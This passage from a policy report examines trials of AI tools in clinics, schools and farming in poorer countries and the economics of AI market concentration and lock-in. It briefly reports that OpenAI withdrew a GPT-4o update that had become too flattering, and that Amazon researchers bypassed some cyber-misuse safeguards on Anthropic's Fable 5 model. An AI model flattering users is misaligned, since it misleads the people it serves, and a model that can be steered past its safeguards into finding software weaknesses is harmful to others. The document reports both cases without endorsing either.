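An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), sounds much more positive. It compared 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had given AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 doctors who checked the notes of 5,666 visits for errors. However, these doctors did not know which clinicians had used AI.

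Both studies found better care as judged from the notes, and neither found a significant difference in how patients fared, so they agree more than their headlines suggest. In the earlier study's follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Fewer than 40% of patients answered, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

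Most errors in the notes do not make a patient visibly worse within two weeks. Korom and colleagues calculate that AI Consult prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits. If that was a 13% reduction, the doctors must have found treatment errors in more than half the visits without AI. Yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the later trial. Many of the errors were things like missing advice on when to come back, and many common illnesses get better whatever the clinician does. If treatment failures also fell by 13%, they would drop from 20 to about 17 per 1,000 patients. That would be worth having at four cents a patient, but the later trial could not detect such a small change.

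The clinics also promoted the tool differently in the two studies. During most of the earlier one, Penda coached clinicians who ignored red alerts, told them how they compared with colleagues and appointed enthusiasts in each clinic to help the others. The benefit grew after this coaching began. In the later trial, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool, so it was a better test of ordinary conditions but a weaker test of what the tool can do.

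The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the trial's control group may have already used AI Consult for weeks and kept the habits they learned. During the earlier study, the share of visits in which clinicians triggered a red alert at the first attempt fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they did learn from the tool. Any such learning in the control group would make the trial understate the tool's effect.

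### Mathematics in Sierra Leone and English in Nigeria

The school trials have found clearer gains than the health trials, although they measured test scores over a couple of months. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and the education organisation Fab AI, reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half of the classes in each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that asks pupils questions instead of just giving answers. Teachers used it in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks.

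In each lesson, the teacher explained the aim, and pupils then worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, with one typing and the other taking notes. Afterwards the class discussed what they had learned. Teachers wrote the opening prompts themselves after about a day of training. The control classes' teachers also attended this training.

Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher in the final test, after adjustment for their starting scores. A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of this size would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Without the adjustment, the gain is 0.216 and not statistically significant, but the adjustment is reasonable because the Gemini classes started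 slightly behind.

The effect also varied widely. Grade 8 classes gained about 0.35 standard deviations, while grade 7 classes did slightly worse with Gemini than without it. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so their poor result may be due to chance, but it doesn't support using the tool with younger pupils. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. A pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained an estimated 0.45 standard deviations, while one who started equally far below gained only about 0.06, so the tool would do little for a ministry that wants to help struggling pupils.

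The Gemini classes had devices, pair work and a carefully structured lesson as well as the chatbot, while the control classes carried on as usual, so the trial does not show how much of the gain came from the AI. A third group with the same devices and lesson plan but ordinary learning software would have helped to separate the AI's effect from that of the other changes. The trial may also understate the gain, because many teachers taught classes in both groups. Some said they prepared lessons with Gemini almost every day, which could have improved their control classes too.

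*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised World Bank trial of English tutoring for first-year senior secondary pupils in Nigeria. The pupils used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, for six weeks. Their scores in English, the main subject of the trial, rose by 0.23 standard deviations. The figure people usually quote, 0.31, is for the overall test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI that pupils would naturally pick up by using a chatbot. Girls benefited most, as did pupils who started with better marks.

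### What "years of learning" means

Reports on both trials also express the gains as years of learning, which gives much more striking figures. De Simone and colleagues equate the Nigerian gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. Writing for Google, Ghahramani (2026) says in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that the Gemini classes made 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in eight weeks. Readers could easily take this to mean that the pupils learned more than a year's worth of mathematics in about 15 hours with a chatbot.

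The conversion divides the gain in test scores by the amount that pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically gain in a year. For 0.258 standard deviations to equal 1.2 to 1.7 years, these pupils must typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. The figure in years is large largely because they learn so little in a year. In the Sierra Leone trial, the control classes made almost no measurable progress between the two tests. The Gemini pupils did not cover a year and a half of the syllabus, and half of the test questions were on topics that their classes had studied during the trial.

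A gain over a few weeks may also fade. Pupils took the final test when the lessons ended, so it did not measure what they remembered a term later. Teachers reported that children rushed to class to use Gemini, and some of that enthusiasm may wear off as the tablets become familiar. Ghahramani points out that 69% of pupils reached the target of 12 hours, compared with about 5% in typical voluntary programmes. But these pupils used Gemini in timetabled lessons supervised by a teacher.

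Google's role is another reason for caution, since it supplied the product, helped design the trial and led the report. But the safeguards were fairly strong. The team published its analysis plan in advance, and an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The Nigerian result also eases the concern, because a development bank that doesn't sell chatbots found a gain of about the same size with a different company's product. I worry more about what will happen when schools use these tools without the extra help that both trials provided.

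### Estonia's national programme

AI Leap is Estonia's AI programme for upper secondary schools. About 20,000 pupils and 4,900 teachers are taking part, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. The pupils' learning app is a version of ChatGPT that the programme's team adapted to Estonian teaching. Estonia is a high-income country with good internet connections and plenty of computers, so poor infrastructure couldn't explain any disappointing results there.

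Take-up among pupils has been modest. All of them could use the app from late January 2026, but by March 7,700 had activated an account and just under half of those used it each week, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. That is fewer than 4,000 weekly users, less than a fifth of the pupils in the programme. *Tehisaru* (2026), a first-person account in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, draws on interviews with 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five schools. Its author was surprised by how much the schools differed, and at some of them people did not even know how to create an account.

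Teachers have been keener. OpenAI published the programme's first-year figures in November 2026, in a report introduced by *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of that report, mentions a survey in which 794 of 828 teachers had used AI in their work. Those who estimated how much time it saved them gave an average of 1.8 hours a week. The pupils' app scored only 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction among 182 respondents. The time savings are teachers' own guesses, and people who like AI may have been more willing to answer the survey.

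None of this shows whether pupils learn more. OpenAI accepts that accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and it recommends that governments insist on independent evaluations that a supplier cannot refuse. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes a 12-month randomised trial with about 20,000 pupils, which should give a better answer. The company is developing the measures with the University of Tartu and a Stanford research group (*Understanding AI and learning outcomes*). The trial is much longer than those in Sierra Leone and Nigeria, but the supplier is again helping to decide how to measure success.

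Estonia's teachers are not tied to a single product. Most of those in the spring survey used ChatGPT, and a third also used Google's Gemini, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). The pupils' app would be harder to replace.

### Monsoon forecasts and farm advice

The largest farming programme uses AI to forecast the monsoon. In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. Farmers have to decide when to sow before they know whether the rain will last, and a dry spell after the first showers can kill the seedlings. The forecasts gave them up to four weeks' notice. That year the monsoon arrived early and then stalled for about three weeks, and the forecasts predicted the pause.

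The forecasts combined two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and the European weather centre's AIFS, with more than a century of Indian rainfall records. These models learn from past weather to predict rain and are not chatbots. Anyone can download the weights of both, so India could keep running them if Google or the European centre withdrew its support.

The evidence on what farmers did with the messages is thin. In the ministry's telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions, mostly the timing of land preparation and sowing. The surveys had no control group, and some of these farmers would have changed their plans anyway when they saw the sky. The surveys also don't show whether anyone harvested or earned more.

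A randomised trial in the Indian state of Telangana gives better evidence that forecasts can change decisions. The economist Fiona Burlig and colleagues offered a long-range monsoon forecast to farmers in some of the 250 villages they studied. Farmers planted less land if they learned that the rains would come later than they had expected, and spent more on seed, fertiliser and other inputs if the news was good. The forecast came from an older statistical method, and the researchers delivered it in person. The 2025 programme used text messages, which are easier to overlook, so it may have had a smaller effect on each farmer, but it reached far more of them.

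There is less evidence for chatbots that answer farmers' questions. The best randomised trials of farm advice by phone took place before such chatbots existed. Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach pooled several of them in a 2019 article in Science, and found that advice written by people and sent by text or voice message raised yields by about 4% and the odds of using recommended inputs by 22%. A chatbot can answer a question about one farmer's field, which ought to make it more useful, but it can also mistake one pest for another and lead the farmer to buy the wrong chemical. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to run trials that follow farmers to the harvest.

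### How far the results needed a frontier model

None of these trials compared two AI models, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on how each tool works.

| Programme | Who ran the study | Design and size | Main result | Model | Could another model replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, Kenya (Agweyu and colleagues) | Kenyan and British researchers and PATH | Randomised, 103 clinicians, 9,691 patients | No significant change in treatment failure | GPT-4o | Probably, if it answers quickly |
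| AI Consult, Kenya (Korom and colleagues) | Penda Health and OpenAI | Randomised rollout, 106 clinicians, 39,849 visits | 16% fewer diagnostic errors | GPT-4o | Probably, if it answers quickly |
| Guided Learning, Sierra Leone (Google & Fab AI) | Google and Fab AI | Randomised, 48 classes, 1,763 pupils, eight weeks | 0.258 standard deviations in mathematics | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | Perhaps, but the mode belongs to Google's app |
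| English tutoring, Nigeria (De Simone and colleagues) | World Bank | Randomised, six weeks | 0.23 standard deviations in English | GPT-4, through Copilot | Probably, since Copilot is a general chatbot |
| AI Leap, Estonia | The programme, with OpenAI and universities | 12-month randomised trial, about 20,000 pupils | No learning results yet | A version of ChatGPT | Yes, after new adaptation and tests |
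| Monsoon forecasts, India | Agriculture ministry | Surveys without a control group; messages to 38 million farmers | 31% to 52% of surveyed farmers changed plans | NeuralGCM and AIFS | Already open to download |

Korom and colleagues explain that Penda chose GPT-4o for medical advice because the most capable type of model, which reasons at length before answering, was too slow for a busy consultation. AI Consult uses a general model with written instructions and examples, and its designers made it possible to substitute a cheaper or better one. The instructions are public, so another clinic could try them with a different model.

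Schools in Sierra Leone had less control over which model they used. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with 3.0 Pro in mid-November, six weeks into the trial, as part of a general update to its app. The change probably gave pupils a better tutor, but the schools had no say in it. A teacher could ask another chatbot to pose questions instead of giving answers, and could keep the same lesson plan and pair work, but it is unknown whether pupils would learn as much.

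The Nigerian pupils made their gains with GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Models that anyone can download now score higher than GPT-4 on general tests of ability. A benefit of this size therefore no longer depends on having one of the world's best models, although the downloadable models may not teach as well, particularly in languages they handle badly.

Before it used a language model, Penda built simple decision trees into its electronic records in 2019 and 2020 to remind clinicians of the guidelines for common conditions. Together with other efforts to improve care, these reminders raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, according to Korom and colleagues. Penda moved on to AI because the reminders covered only a narrow set of conditions. But a clinic without such reminders might gain more from a cheap set of rules than Penda did from GPT-4o.

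### What else held the gains back

AI can help only to the extent that people can act on its advice. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. A nurse who works alone may benefit more from a second opinion than Penda's clinicians, who already had regular audits and feedback. But that nurse may also have no time to read the AI's alerts and nobody to refer patients to.

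Penda's clinics also have laboratories and pharmacies on site. Its engineers still had to stop the tool from asking for tests that the clinics could not do, and a rural public clinic could do fewer. Even at Penda, Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians tested only about one in twenty of the patients they had identified as at risk of diabetes, with or without AI. A more accurate diagnosis from a better model would also be of little use if the medicine were out of stock.

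AI Consult needs electricity, a connection and computers that respond quickly. When Penda first gave it to many clinicians at once, answers came so slowly that engineers had to rewrite parts of the software to bring the wait below three seconds. In Sierra Leone, a trained monitor at each of the 12 schools charged the devices before lessons and dealt with technical problems. Teachers still reported that some pupils struggled to read or to use a computer, and they wanted more time with the tool. A ministry that takes Gemini to every school would need people to do the monitors' work and teachers who can plan a good lesson around the chatbot.

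## How wider use can strengthen the leading AI companies

If all the nurses in a country use one company's assistant, the company can spread the cost of its model over more requests. It may also earn fees, learn from the nurses' questions and become harder to replace. Critics of concentration often argue that these gains reinforce one another. In the World Bank's version, more users bring a company more and better data, which improves its models. Better models strengthen its market position, which attracts more users. Privileged access to chips, cloud services and exclusive datasets adds to the advantage.

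How well the loop works depends on who uses the AI. A software firm that pays by the token brings an AI company revenue, while a clinic using free credits costs it money to serve. Each link in the loop therefore needs separate testing for nurses, pupils and farmers in poorer countries.

### Spreading the cost of training

If a company spends a fixed amount F to develop a model, uses it to answer Q requests before replacing it, and spends c to serve each request, its average cost per request is F/Q + c.

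Suppose that training a model costs $10 billion (F) and serving each request costs one cent (c). A company that serves a trillion requests in a year spends two cents per request, one on training and one on serving. A rival with an equally good model but only 100 billion requests spends eleven cents per request, ten on training and one on serving. If both charge three cents per request, the larger company makes a $10 billion profit and the smaller one loses $8 billion.

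The cost of training also limits the number of suppliers. If customers make M requests in total and pay a price p for each, then n equal suppliers each have (p − c)M/n left after paying c to serve each request. Each needs at least F to cover training, so n can't exceed (p − c)M/F. With two trillion requests at three cents each, customers pay $40 billion more than it costs to serve them, which is enough for four suppliers if F is $10 billion. If F triples to $30 billion, there is room for only one.

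This is why Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, see a growing force towards natural monopoly, where one supplier can serve the market more cheaply than several. They cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models has roughly tripled each year. But better models also attract more use. If total requests triple along with F, the market in the example still has room for four suppliers. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

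The documents Anthropic published before its share sale show how large F is in practice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers' requests. It spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts that last figure at $8.945 billion. Anthropic therefore spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving requests and 55 to 60 cents on computing for future models.

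A company has to continue such spending because it must replace its model when a rival releases a better one. If the larger company in the example has to do so after six months instead of a year, each model answers half as many requests and training costs two cents per request instead of one. Rapid replacement also weakens an incumbent's advantage, because a newcomer only has to pay for one model that is good by current standards, not match everything the incumbent has spent. Korinek and Vipra give the example of xAI, which reached the top three on a popular leaderboard within 17 months of its founding. But the newcomer then has to pay for the next model too, so the companies at the top may change while their number stays small.

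Use in clinics hardly affects this calculation. A billion visits a year, with one request each, would add 0.1% to the larger company's trillion requests and lower its average cost by a thousandth of a cent. Ten requests per visit would lower it by about a hundredth of a cent. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's report, correctly argues that every additional country tied to a technological ecosystem adds to its economies of scale, but short questions from clinics add very little. If the requests are free, they bring in no money to pay for training.

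The same visits could matter much more to a small competitor. Suppose a Kenyan developer needs $20 million to build a medical model and expects it to handle 50 million visits. The fixed cost alone is $0.40 per visit, ten times what Penda Health paid to run OpenAI's model. With 500 million visits, it would fall to $0.04. If OpenAI takes the 50 million visits at $0.04 each, it earns only $2 million, a trivial amount for OpenAI, but the Kenyan developer loses its market. A developer who starts from an open-weight model would need less money and would be less vulnerable to this kind of competition.

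### Fees from clinics and schools

At Penda's $0.04 per patient, health programmes covering a billion clinic visits a year would bring AI companies roughly $40 million. A billion is a generous assumption, since it would take more than 2,500 networks of Penda's size to handle that many visits.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The billion visits would therefore add less than 0.1%, or about seven hours' worth of revenue. Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent period extended to a full year, and OpenAI declined to explain its method. But even if its true revenue were half as high, the visits would add only 0.16%.

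The fees also wouldn't pay for much research. If Anthropic served the billion visits at its usual margin over serving costs, it would have $34 million left, enough for about 15 hours of its research computing at the early 2026 rate.

The $40 million leaves out several larger sources of income:

- *More computing per visit.* Penda's tool makes short checks of a patient's notes. An AI agent that reads the whole history and books a follow-up would process far more text. If this raised the cost to $0.40 a visit, the total would be $400 million, or 0.8% of OpenAI's revenue.
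- *Consumer subscriptions.* If 20 million people in poorer countries paid $5 a month after a free period, they would bring in $1.2 billion a year, thirty times as much as the clinics.
- *Advertising.* OpenAI told Forlini that its advertising business is "scaling rapidly", so people who never pay can still bring in revenue. However, advertisers usually pay much less to reach people in poor countries.
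- *Cloud contracts.* A ministry that puts its patient records, email and AI tools on one company's cloud pays for storage and software every month, whether or not the nurses ask anything.
- *Chips and data centres.* At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the 300,000 chips that Washington has authorised for Qatar would cost $9 billion, over 200 times as much as the billion clinic visits.

The largest sums therefore go to companies that sell hardware and cloud services, and most of the buyers are governments and firms with money. Clinics and schools bring AI developers very little direct revenue. A programme could bring in more if people who first use a chatbot at work later pay for it at home, but none of the trials in health or education measured whether they do.

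### What suppliers learn from use

A nurse's question can help an AI supplier as input data and as training data. When the nurse asks a model to check a patient's notes, the notes are input data. They become training data only if the company keeps them and uses them to adjust a model. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, the economist Joshua Gans separates the markets for training data, input data and AI predictions. As Korinek and Vipra summarise the argument, training data mainly affects who can enter a market, while input data affects the cost and quality of services already in it.

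Contracts for schools and businesses usually rule out training on their data, unlike most consumer terms. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would no longer train on text sent through its API unless the customer agreed, and that it would keep the text for 30 days by default. So a nurse with a personal account may give the company more training data than a ministry with a national contract. Even when a contract bans training, the supplier can usually still count requests, see which features people use and notice where its service fails.

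There is good evidence that data from users can improve a model. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described using tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from customers trying out the API, to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. Paid workers wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own attempts. Evaluators preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But the paid workers supplied much of the useful information, and a company with a few thousand active customers could collect that many prompts.

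User feedback can also do harm. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company thought one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Korinek and Vipra accept that the data loop is real but conclude that user data is "not the main source of quality gains". They also cite Gans's finding that companies that are behind can benefit more from new data than the leader, if the value of each additional piece falls quickly enough. Suppose a model's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. An extra million examples would then reduce errors by 0.5% for a leader that has 100 million and by 29% for a follower that has one million, though the leader would still have the better model.

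Many of the questions from clinics would also be poor training data, because the supplier never learns whether the answer was right. In Nairobi, researchers had to phone patients to find out whether they had recovered, and the researchers kept that information. A tutoring app gets feedback much sooner. If a pupil reads an explanation and then solves the next problem, the app records both, and its owner can compare explanations across a million children. If the contract allows the supplier to use the data, schools may provide more valuable data than clinics.

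Languages are another exception to the rule that more data adds little. Most African languages have fewer than ten hours of clearly licensed, usable audio, according to the World Bank. If 10,000 farmers each spoke to an assistant for one minute a day, they would produce about 167 hours of speech daily. The first supplier to reach these farmers could quickly have more recordings than any public collection, though it would need permission to use the recordings and people to transcribe some of them. Its lead might not last, because recordings can be cheap to collect. A partnership in Malawi collected more than 10,000 hours of Chichewa at a preliminary estimated cost of less than $10 an hour.

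*AI's Political Impact* also argues that companies gain more from user data than users do. One person's data adds almost nothing to what a company can predict about that person, but it helps the company predict what similar people will do. For instance, a farmer's question about a pest is worth little to the farmer once it is answered, but a company could combine it with thousands of others to learn where the pest is spreading and what farmers will want to buy. A single farmer can't bargain over this data, because the company loses almost nothing if one farmer refuses to share it. Giving individuals ownership of their data would therefore change little, so the chapter recommends collective arrangements instead.

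The argument convincingly explains why users have so little bargaining power. It is weaker evidence that the leading AI companies are pulling ahead, because the chapter asserts that the loop makes it harder for newcomers to catch up but doesn't measure the effect. Data that is valuable for predicting what people will buy may also do little to help diagnose a fever. The chapter also reports that 73% of developing countries have data protection laws, compared with 98% of advanced economies, and that governments rarely enforce them.

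### What it costs to leave

Even if a supplier earns and learns little from a ministry, the ministry may find it hard to leave. It saves money by switching if

(current price − rival's price) × visits per year × years of the contract > retraining + rebuilding + retesting

where the right-hand side is the cost of retraining staff, rebuilding the software and testing the new system's safety. The table works through this for two invented ministries that pay $0.04 a visit and could pay a rival $0.01 under a three-year contract.

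| | Large country | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per year | 10 million | 2 million |
| Saving over three years | $900,000 | $180,000 |
| Retraining nurses, at $20 each | $400,000 (20,000 nurses) | $80,000 (4,000 nurses) |
| Rebuilding the software | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Retesting safety | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Total cost of leaving | $1,000,000 | $680,000 |
| Price difference at which leaving pays | 3.3 cents a visit | 11.3 cents a visit |

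Each ministry stays with its current supplier, although the rival charges a quarter of the price. The large country would switch if the contract ran for four years, because it would then save $1.2 million. The small country is much more locked in, because it has to rebuild and retest the same software for a fifth as many visits. Its supplier could charge up to 11.3 cents more than the rival before switching would save the country money. Small countries could switch more easily if several of them shared the cost of testing.

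Costs like these can arise even when two models are equally good. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) explains that customers invest in prompts, guardrails (rules that block unsafe answers) and chains of automated steps, and may have to adapt them all to a new model. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has also identified technical switching costs as a reason customers may stay with a supplier. For a health ministry, I expect retesting would be the hardest part of switching to shorten, because instructions that make one model cautious about a sick baby may not have the same effect on another.

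Falling prices do not necessarily make it easier to leave a supplier. If the current supplier's price falls to 0.4 cents and the rival's to 0.1 cents, the rival still charges a quarter as much. But the large country would save only $90,000 over three years, so it would have no financial reason to spend $1 million on switching. Depending on the supplier might then matter less for the budget than for the quality of the service, the rules on data and the risk that the supplier suddenly withdraws.

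*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) gives another reason why switching suppliers can become harder while prices fall. Suppliers now offer to remember earlier conversations and to store customers' documents in a form their models can search, and customers may find this material difficult to move. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to other software, removes some of the work of switching, but login systems, model selection and the user interface may still be specific to one company.

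The evidence on how often customers switch is mixed. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, closed models (whose weights are not public) handled about 80% of all tokens between May and September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, while open models cost $0.23 and reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) interprets this as evidence of switching costs. It could equally mean that customers think the last 10% of performance is worth paying for, especially since changing models is technically easy on OpenRouter. The paper also mentions that the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the much cheaper Chinese model DeepSeek.

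Anthropic's documents suggest that contracts bind few of its customers. Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and the company is now offering discounts to those who commit to minimum spending over several years. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, or roughly four months of revenue at the previous half-year's rate. Most of these customers are businesses, and many have engineers who can adapt software quickly. A health ministry with two programmers may be unable to leave even if its contract allows it.

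### Why a company might give its product away

Switching costs give a company a reason to charge less than its product costs to provide. The company accepts losses to attract customers, then charges them more once leaving has become difficult. The economists Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro described this pattern in 1988, and *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) calls it "invest then harvest" and applies it to AI.

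In the example of the large country, suppose that serving a visit costs the company one cent. Two free years would cost it $200,000. For the three years after that, it could charge the ministry almost 3.3 cents more per visit than the rival does, which would bring in an extra $1 million. Even if the ministry had only a one-in-four chance of staying at that price, the free offer would be worth making.

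This doesn't always make the customer worse off. If several companies expect to earn $1 million from the ministry later, each has a reason to offer it something now, such as longer free access, training or cash. Competing for the contract can lead them to give the ministry much of that later profit upfront. But the ministry must ask for bids before the nurses get used to one product, and when nurses sign up for free accounts on their own phones, there is no bidding.

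A free offer can also have more innocent explanations. Companies give away limited versions of their chatbots in rich countries too, because people rarely pay for software they haven't tried. A free tier can earn money from advertising, and some donors and companies want more patients to get help. Free credits also cost a company less than their face value. If Anthropic spends 15 cents to serve each dollar's worth of requests, $1 million in usage credits costs it about $150,000, provided it has spare computing capacity.

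The World Bank warns that free access can reinforce a dominant position, because a company can collect data, lock customers in and "potentially later charge fees for access". Free AI programmes in clinics and schools are too recent to show how often companies go on to charge such fees. A free first stage followed by paid projects, as in Chile, could be an attempt to lock customers in or an ordinary trial offer.

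The terms of an offer are better evidence of its purpose than the price. A company that expects to keep customers through quality loses little by fixing the later price in advance and letting the ministry take its records, instructions and test results to a rival, while a company that plans to profit from lock-in loses most of its expected gain. If a supplier refuses such terms, the ministry should count the future cost of leaving as part of the price of the free offer.

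### Competition between suppliers

The market for models has mostly become more competitive as the number of users has grown, which suggests that wider use does not automatically strengthen the leader. In September 2023, the first draft of Korinek and Vipra's paper described GPT-4 as far ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 companies and laboratories had produced models that surpassed the original GPT-4.

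The trend has continued, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from June 2026:

| | January 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of language models for cognitive tasks | 9 | 47 |
| Active language models | 22 | 453 |
| Price index, adjusted for quality | 100 | Just over 20 |

The OECD also found that the number of developers offering the best available performance at some price point rose from two to eight over about three years. A model usually remains the best at its price for only a few months. OpenAI started with by far the most users, but Forlini reports that its annualised revenue hardly changed between September and November 2026 and was about 20% below its internal target, while Google took market share with a new model.

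Open-weight models keep prices down even for customers who don't use them. A ministry that could credibly switch to one can ask its current supplier for a discount. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* notes that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price.

Users can also hold several accounts at once. A third of the Estonian teachers in one survey used Gemini alongside other tools. Korinek and Vipra point out that flat subscription fees discourage people from signing up with several companies. Free versions don't, so people who can't afford a subscription may be less attached to one company than those who can. But they may still keep using the first chatbot they learned, and Korinek and Vipra regard such inertia as a serious obstacle for competitors.

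Cheaper tokens do not guarantee cheaper services, because AI agents use many more tokens for each task, as the OECD points out. Prices can also fall while margins stay high. Anthropic's revenue and serving costs imply a margin of about 85%, the figure in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Two years earlier, Korinek and Vipra had reported that leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. Anthropic can now charge much more than its serving costs and still grow, although it spends most of the difference on research.

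The other limit is that competing models may run on the same infrastructure. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns that a wide choice of products can hide dependence on one cloud company or chip supplier. Anthropic, for example, has promised to buy at least $475 billion worth of cloud computing, most of it from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. A clinic that switches models may still be paying for the same data centres. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, also find that compute remains the most important bottleneck, even though the use of efficient open models has increased dramatically. Wider use of almost any model adds to the demand for chips and data centres, so it may strengthen the companies that control them even while developers compete fiercely.

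Competition among developers could also weaken through what Korinek and Vipra call an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a company uses its best model to develop the next one faster than its rivals can. If progress doesn't become too difficult, the leader may keep extending its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a plan based on this loop, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The loop depends on research computing, skilled staff and the models a company uses internally, so a company could pursue it without any users in Lagos or Jakarta, as long as investors and richer customers funded it.

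### Which links are strongest

For programmes in clinics, schools and farming, the links rank as follows, from strongest to weakest.

| Link | Effect of these programmes | When it would be stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | Substantial for a ministry that builds one supplier's model into its software | Small countries, few engineers, records that are hard to move |
| Data | Limited, and contracts often exclude training | Speech in poorly covered languages, tutoring apps, personal accounts |
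| Scale | Tiny for a leading company | Where the same users could have supported a local developer |
| Revenue | Under 0.1% of OpenAI's revenue for a billion clinic visits | Mass subscriptions, cloud contracts, AI agents |

The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has measured all four links in the same programme. It also shows that a supplier can gain a lot of power over a health ministry without gaining much on its rivals, because the ministry's fees and data are too small to produce a better model. The loop is therefore a weak explanation for why a few companies lead the world in AI. It would be more plausible if hundreds of millions of people in poorer countries began to pay for subscriptions or moved their records and businesses onto the same few clouds.

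Research on firms also suggests that using AI and developing it have different effects. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds no significant link between a firm's adoption of non-generative AI and its market power, but it finds that sales are more concentrated where AI innovation is more concentrated. These are correlations, and they concern firms rather than clinics.

A ministry that is locked in to its AI supplier has a problem even if that supplier's share of the world market never changes. The OECD warns that countries which rely on imported AI may face higher prices, interrupted services and export controls.

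## How governments can cut off access to AI

A health ministry can sign a fair contract with a reliable supplier and still lose its AI tool, because the supplier has to obey the government of the country where it is based. That government can ban the supplier from serving foreigners, decide which foreigners it may serve, or demand something from foreign governments in exchange for access. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreigners' use of two new American models, and within hours nobody in the world could use either of them.

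### Power at the hub of a network

Many global networks run through a few hubs. Banks in different countries, for instance, send each other payment instructions through a single messaging system, SWIFT. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from the network, which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies Farrell and Newman's account to AI, where the hubs are a handful of models and the cloud infrastructure that serves them.

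Cut-offs and surveillance need different defences. A ministry can limit the damage from a cut-off by keeping a second supplier, but a second foreign supplier does not stop surveillance and may add another government that can demand the data. Storing records at home only partly protects them from surveillance. *AI's Political Impact* points out that the laws of a cloud company's home country may still apply to data the company keeps abroad, for example in a serious criminal investigation.

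### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury secretary, which set off a 24-hour scramble.

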